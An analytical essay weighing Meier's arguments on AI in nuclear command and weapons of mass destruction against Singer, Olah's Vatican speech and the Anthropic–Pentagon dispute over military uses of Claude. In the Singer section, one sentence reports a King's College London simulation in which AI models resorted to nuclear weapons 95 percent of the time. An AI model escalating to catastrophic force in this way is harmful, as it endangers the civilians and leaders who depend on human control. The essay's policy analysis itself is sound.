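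Meier also wrote that "all nuclear weapon states" had begun to integrate AI into their command systems. Whether that is true depends on what counts as AI. Since the Cold War, nuclear-armed states have used programs that follow fixed rules, for example to plan launches and guide missiles, and they have partly automated their early warning. If such programs count, Meier's statement is probably true of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT. But his concerns about faulty data and bias mostly apply to newer systems that learn from data, and there is less evidence that these states have begun to integrate those.

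Saltini wrote only that the five were "considering" such integration, and stressed that most information about their command systems is secret. Bajema and Zarka reported that "several" nuclear-armed states were testing or using AI to support functions such as early warning and targeting. Waslekar wrote in a newspaper essay, *A nuclear war started by AI sounds like sci-fiction. It isn’t* (2025), that all five use AI to detect threats and select targets, though none of them says it uses AI in its launch command. Public evidence thus supports "several" better than "all", and none of these accounts establishes that India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, the four nuclear-armed states outside the recognised five, use AI in these ways.

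Meier was also slightly too confident that the states agreed a human must always stay involved before a launch. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had said so in a joint paper in 2022. Russia had made no comparable statement by the time Saltini wrote, although Russian experts generally expected humans to keep making the decision. Meier acknowledged that states may mean quite different things by human control.

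### Would leaders let AI decide?

The most direct challenge to fears about AI and nuclear war comes from Peter W. Singer, a US writer on war and technology. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (Singer, 2026) responded to the attention given to a King's College London simulation in which AI models resorted to nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time. Singer argued that no government would give a machine that choice, because political leaders trust their own judgement too much to hand over the most important decision of their lives, and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power.

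Singer also thought that armed forces had little military reason to use AI in nuclear decisions. They want AI to help them repeatedly find and hit moving targets in conventional war, as the United States and Israel did in the 2026 war with Iran. Nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. This is useful evidence about China's priorities, but it shows less than Singer suggests because a military is unlikely to advertise its most secret nuclear projects.

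Singer and Meier agree more about the dangers than the title of Singer's article implies. Singer feared that AI would intensify arms races, lead governments to misjudge each other and leave them less time to think. AI-assisted hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre around radars and defences, could cut the time for a nuclear decision from 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten. Meier had made much the same argument about fear and haste in 2024, and had not predicted that leaders would let a machine launch the weapons.

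Singer dismissed rules that keep AI away from nuclear weapons as symbolic and would rather limit hypersonic weapons, while Meier wanted limits on AI inside the command system as well. Singer's point about self-confident leaders does not help much here, because a leader who keeps the decision still depends on what the warning system reports and which options the staff present. Saltini warned that officers might trust AI too much, or find that it works too fast for them to check. A president could then make the decision personally but base it on a false alarm.

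### Slowing the merger

Meier called slowing AI's development "a fool's errand". Meier wanted governments instead to slow its integration into the research, production and military planning behind weapons of mass destruction, and to keep AI in conventional forces from spilling over into the use of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

Part of the reason was that AI can also help arms control. Inspectors and analysts have to go through huge amounts of data, and AI can pick out unusual patterns that may point to a violation. In a crisis, better information could help a government see that an attack is not under way. Meier thought researchers and governments had neglected these uses. In May 2025, the ELN held a side event on using AI to reduce nuclear risk. But Saltini pointed out that false or manipulated data could make a state that keeps an agreement appear to be violating it.

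Meier's distinction works best for nuclear command. A government decides what to connect to its warning systems, and can delay a connection without slowing AI elsewhere. The distinction works less well for chemistry and biology, where Meier's main example was software for designing medicines. Such software can be dangerous without being merged with a weapons programme, because the toxicity predictions that help protect patients can also help someone make a poison. Slowing the merger in these fields would mean restricting civilian research or access to the models, which comes close to slowing AI itself.

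The law is stronger on chemical and biological weapons, though. The conventions on them ban any agent intended for other than peaceful purposes, no matter how its makers found it. Meier therefore saw no need to start from scratch, but he wanted the OPCW to watch closely how AI challenges the chemical weapons ban. No nuclear-armed state accepts a similar ban on nuclear weapons, and Meier considered the risk of their use the most pressing.

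### What Meier proposed, and what followed

Meier proposed that the nuclear-weapon states carry out failsafe reviews to examine whether they could always keep control of their weapons, even with AI in the system. He presented these reviews as a step towards the safeguards called for in a US-led political declaration on military AI. The declaration's first version, of February 2023, included a passage on human control over nuclear use. The United States removed it in November 2023, reportedly because states that reject nuclear weapons feared the passage would make those weapons look legitimate. The declaration was therefore a weaker basis for nuclear rules by the time Meier wrote.

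At a summit in Seoul in September 2024, France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States supported a document calling for human control over all actions critical to nuclear use. China attended but did not sign. Singer noted that a US defence law for 2025 also calls for keeping a human in the loop. These commitments establish who should decide, while a failsafe review would check whether the equipment and procedures can be trusted.

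Meier also suggested that the nuclear-weapon states could pledge not to use AI to interfere with an adversary's nuclear command. A state that finds an intruder in its warning system may take it for the start of an attack. But the pledge would be hard to verify because states hide such operations. Even a promise to keep humans in control is difficult to check from outside.

Meier asked all states to be as open as possible about using AI in biodefence, the work of preparing for biological attacks, because others can easily mistake biodefence for work on weapons. The toxic-molecule experiment shows why this is difficult. The researchers withheld their list of molecules for security reasons, so nobody else could check how toxic the molecules were. States could still disclose that an experiment is taking place, and why, without publishing dangerous results.

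Meier thought the most important single step would be an understanding between China and the United States on the military misuse of AI. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed in November 2023 to consult more on AI and other subjects, but Meier wrote that China had been hesitant to talk since then. However, delegations from the two countries had met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six weeks before his article appeared, though it was unclear whether they would meet again.

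On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China thereby accepted a principle close to the one it had declined to sign in Seoul. Singer thought the two leaders had conceded nothing, since neither would ever have given up the decision. Saltini welcomed the talks but considered such commitments insufficient. The statement covers the final decision but not the warning systems and strike plans that worried Meier more.

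Meier also hoped that talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, would help set limits for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. An expert group there was trying to spell out what the laws of war require of autonomous weapons. Meier's former colleagues at IFSH had been less hopeful in 2021, when they wrote that the United States, Russia, China and other states wanted to keep developing these weapons, and that this prevented significant progress towards rules or a ban.

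In 2024, Meier was also hopeful about AI companies, and thought the dominance of a few large firms was an advantage for regulators. Meier noted that some of these firms probably had more political influence than small states. Two years later, Meier judged the companies much more harshly.

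## Why does Meier say that AI companies cannot be relied on to limit the risks?

Meier distrusts AI companies to limit the risks because a leading figure in the industry, Chris Olah, admitted that they have incentives to do the wrong thing and then, as Meier saw it, left other people to deal with the consequences. Olah is a co-founder of Anthropic, the US company that makes the AI model Claude. He spoke at the Vatican on 25 May 2026, when Pope Leo XIV presented *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal papal teaching letter) on AI. Meier responded two weeks later in a European Leadership Network commentary, *Want to prevent nuclear war caused by AI? Count the private sector out* (2026).

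### What Olah said

In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, Olah (2026) said that every leading AI company, including Anthropic, works under pressures that can conflict with doing right. He listed geopolitics, pride, ambition, and the need to stay in business and at the front of research. He thought good intentions would not remove these pressures, so it was "enormously important" that people outside them pay close attention, insist on safety and say hard things.

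He then put three questions to the Church. AI might displace human labour on a very large scale, and nobody had a mechanism for sharing the gains beyond the few wealthy nations that develop it. Families would have to work out how to live well once AI models were everywhere. The third question was about the models themselves. Olah leads the research team that studies what happens inside them, and it had found internal states that function like joy, fear or grief, but he did not know what that meant.

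Olah closed by asking religious communities, civil society, scholars and governments to "push events in a better direction" and to tell the companies when they were failing. He did not mention war, weapons or legislation.

### Meier's charge

Meier compared Olah with scientists of the Manhattan Project, the US programme that built the first atomic bombs. Some of them warned policymakers about their invention, and Robert Oppenheimer used his prestige in Washington to promote controls. They failed, but some were willing to suffer serious consequences for trying. Meier thought Olah could have made the Vatican event an "Oppenheimer moment" by accepting the industry's responsibility and outlining ways to tackle the gravest risks.

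Meier wrote that Olah instead evaded that responsibility. Leo had placed it mainly on the people who run or work for AI companies, whereas Olah pointed to incentives and wanted outsiders to keep the companies honest. Meier found it even more irresponsible that Olah seemed to expect the Church to repair the damage, and gave two examples.

Leo had described a new colonialism that extracts health and genetic data from vulnerable regions. Meier contrasted this with Olah's remark that no mechanism existed for sharing AI's benefits, which he called a shrug. The comparison is not quite fair, because Olah was talking about wealth rather than data, and no company could organise worldwide redistribution by itself. Meier's second example is better. Leo had written that those who design or finance products that exploit human weakness bear a moral responsibility, while Olah said that questions about children's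 minds and the future of work were not ones "a lab can answer". Even if a company does not know what makes a good life, it can find out whether its product harms young users, and change it.

Meier found it most telling that Olah said nothing about war. Leo had warned in the encyclical that autonomous weapons make war easier to start and harder for people to control, and that the risk of nuclear war had grown. Leo wanted identifiable people to answer for decisions, moral reflection to take priority over speed, and armed forces to have effective means of protecting civilians. He also raised autonomous weapons in his speech at the event (Holy See Press Office, 2026).

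Olah had seen the encyclical days earlier. He proposed withdrawing from the event because of what Leo had written about AI consciousness, according to a New York Times report that Hale (2026) summarised in *NYT*. The report, which appeared months after Meier's commentary, suggests that Olah could have prepared an answer on war but was more concerned with the passage on AI consciousness.

Meier conceded that Olah had only seven minutes, while Leo had used 42,000 words. He also conceded that Anthropic had stood up to the Pentagon, which Olah could easily have mentioned. Meier suggested, in the form of questions, that Olah kept quiet because Anthropic had supported the US war against Iran, or because it wanted the Pentagon's business back. But Anthropic was suing the Pentagon at the time, and Olah may simply have preferred not to discuss the case in front of the Pope.

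Meier concluded that governments, "particularly legislators", and international organisations would have to impose rules on the companies.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and Iran

Meier wrote that the Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic abandon "all principles regarding human control in warfare". The dispute was narrower. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), explained in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that he refused to allow two uses of Claude, mass surveillance within the United States and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use".

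Only the second exception concerned human control, and Amodei did not present it as permanent. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical for defence but that current AI was too unreliable, and he had offered to help improve it. He accepted most other military work, including operational planning and cyber operations. Neither exception mentioned nuclear weapons. The German broadcaster DW reported that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that the Pentagon wanted weapons that operate without human involvement.

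Meier's claim about Iran is better supported. On 27 February 2026, Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. The United States attacked Iran the next day, and two sources quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* said it used Claude in the attack. According to Quartz, a business news site, the Wall Street Journal reported that the uses included identifying targets and simulating battles. The Pentagon did not say exactly how it was using the model.

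Anthropic was also a willing supplier. On 5 March, during the war, Amodei (2026) promised in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the company would keep providing models at nominal cost, with support from its engineers, for as long as the transition took and the government allowed it. Meier's phrase "actively supported" is therefore fair. A misdirected strike reportedly killed more than 150 schoolchildren in Iran. Observers asked whether AI had contributed, but Quartz noted that nobody outside the Pentagon knew. Olah may not have known either, but his speech on AI and human dignity was an obvious place to acknowledge the question.

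Meier also wrote that Anthropic was "desperately" trying to get back into business with the Pentagon. People at the company, and others advising Amodei, were indeed pushing to revive the talks, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But Anthropic was suing at the same time, which a desperate supplier would not usually do. In August, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Judge* (2026), a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. A second, narrower case was still pending.

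This dispute supports Meier's conclusion better than Olah's speech does. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's move against Anthropic. A company that refuses a customer on principle may lose that customer to a competitor, whereas a law would bind both companies.

The dispute also exposes a gap in Meier's argument, because he did not discuss what to do when the government that should regulate AI is also the customer. In this case the government was demanding fewer limits and the company was defending two of them. With nuclear weapons, the government is always the customer, because only states run the systems that control them. Meier's emphasis on legislators is a partial answer, since a parliament can restrict its own defence ministry.

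### Regulation or responsibility?

Others who followed the event thought Olah was asking for outside control. Reuters' *Anthropic's Olah says AI must be guided from outside Big Tech* (2026) described the speech as a call for greater oversight from governments, religious leaders and civil society. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Who is Chris Olah?*, understood it to mean that outsiders must supervise the industry. Both accounts go slightly beyond what Olah said. He asked for critics and moral voices, but neither requested nor opposed inspectors or penalties.

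Olah's account of incentives is nevertheless a good argument for Meier's position. If commercial pressure influences even well-meaning people, criticism alone will probably not be enough. Binding rules would relieve some of that pressure because they would also apply to competitors.

Olah and Meier disagree mainly about responsibility. Olah used the incentives to explain why his industry needs outsiders. Meier thought that someone who knows his work may do harm should also say what he will do about it. Meier has a point, since a co-founder helps decide how a company responds to its incentives. The comparison with Oppenheimer is less convincing. The Manhattan Project's scientists worked for a government and did not own the bomb, while Quiroz-Gutierrez put Olah's fortune at just under 8 billion dollars. That wealth may increase Olah's responsibility, but it also makes him less likely to break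 with the industry. The scientists' warnings failed, so a braver speech might not have achieved much.

Shlomit Wagman drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same event. She had chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (Wagman, 2026) interprets Olah's words, and similar ones by Amodei, as an admission that AI companies cannot govern themselves alone. She thinks a company that slows down by itself only falls behind its rivals.

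Wagman proposed that a broad coalition such as the G20 agree on basic norms. Panels of experts from the public and private sectors would then assess companies and states, and those that complied would gain trust and market access. She rejected nuclear arms control as the model. States built nuclear weapons in identifiable facilities and tested them in ways others could verify, whereas private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure around the world.

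Wagman and Meier both want enforceable outside rules, but Wagman would give the companies a part in applying them. She is probably right that regulators need insiders who understand how these systems fail. But industry members of a panel would be judging compliance with rules that cost their own companies money, which is the conflict of interest Olah described. Meier's title, taken literally, would exclude the companies altogether. The text argues only that governments cannot count on their help, which leaves room for making them disclose what they know.

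The magazine Meier used to write for published a second reading from the arms-control field. In *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*, Cusimano Love (2026) thought Leo wanted everyone, including AI developers, to help build peace. She also quoted his statement that "merely regulating" AI is insufficient, because it must also be free from monopolistic control and open to debate. Meier's demand that governments regulate AI like any other new technology is more modest.

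No published reply to Meier from Olah or Anthropic has come to light.

### How much can one speech show?

A short address by one co-founder, mostly about questions for the Church, is weak evidence of what an industry will do. On 4 June, four days before Meier's commentary appeared, Anthropic published a warning by Jack Clark and Marina Favaro that AI might soon be able to design its own successors. They wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI, according to the National Catholic Register's *Anthropic Urges 'Pause' or 'Slowdown' of AI Development After Leo's Encyclical* (2026). Meier did not mention the warning, although it counts against the claim that such companies will be of no help.

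It does not count for much, though. Clark and Favaro thought a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up, and that several laboratories in several countries would have to agree to it. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called this an "extremely complex process of AI arms control". Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. A company that will slow down only if its rivals do needs governments to hold all of them to it.

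Meier's title is harder to defend. Apart from the opening about the Manhattan Project and a sentence noting that Leo had described the growing risk of nuclear war, the commentary contains little on nuclear weapons. Meier did not explain how AI might cause a nuclear war or what AI companies could do to prevent one. The explanation is in the 2024 article, where the danger comes mainly from how states build AI into their warning systems and strike plans. Companies could still help, for example by telling a government that a model is too unreliable for such work, as Amodei did with autonomous weapons.

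### A change since 2024?

In the 2024 article, Meier called it futile to try to slow AI's development. In 2026 Meier quoted, with evident approval, Leo's call for political involvement "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating". This is probably a change of emphasis rather than a reversal, because Meier already wanted in 2024 to slow AI's spread into weapons of mass destruction, and Leo does not specify in the quoted sentence what politics should slow, or by how much. Meier added no proposal for slowing AI research itself.

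Meier's view of the companies changed. In 2024 Meier thought it "advantageous" for regulators that a few big companies dominated the market. Two years later Meier quoted Leo's warning that power in the hands of a few tends to become opaque and escape public oversight. These views are compatible, since a concentrated market leaves a government fewer companies to regulate but makes each better able to resist. In 2024, however, Meier had also praised a draft UN text under which states would develop rules for military AI while consulting industry, and welcomed the efforts of countries with large AI companies to promote responsible use. By June 2026 the United States had blacklisted one of those companies over two limits on military use, and Meier no longer expected the industry to help.

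Meier already distrusted the companies' own safeguards in 2024 and wanted states to make the rules. The 2024 article covered only weapons of mass destruction and recommended specific steps to particular governments. The 2026 commentary also covers harm to children, democracy and the environment, but Meier did not name a law, treaty or institution that should regulate AI.
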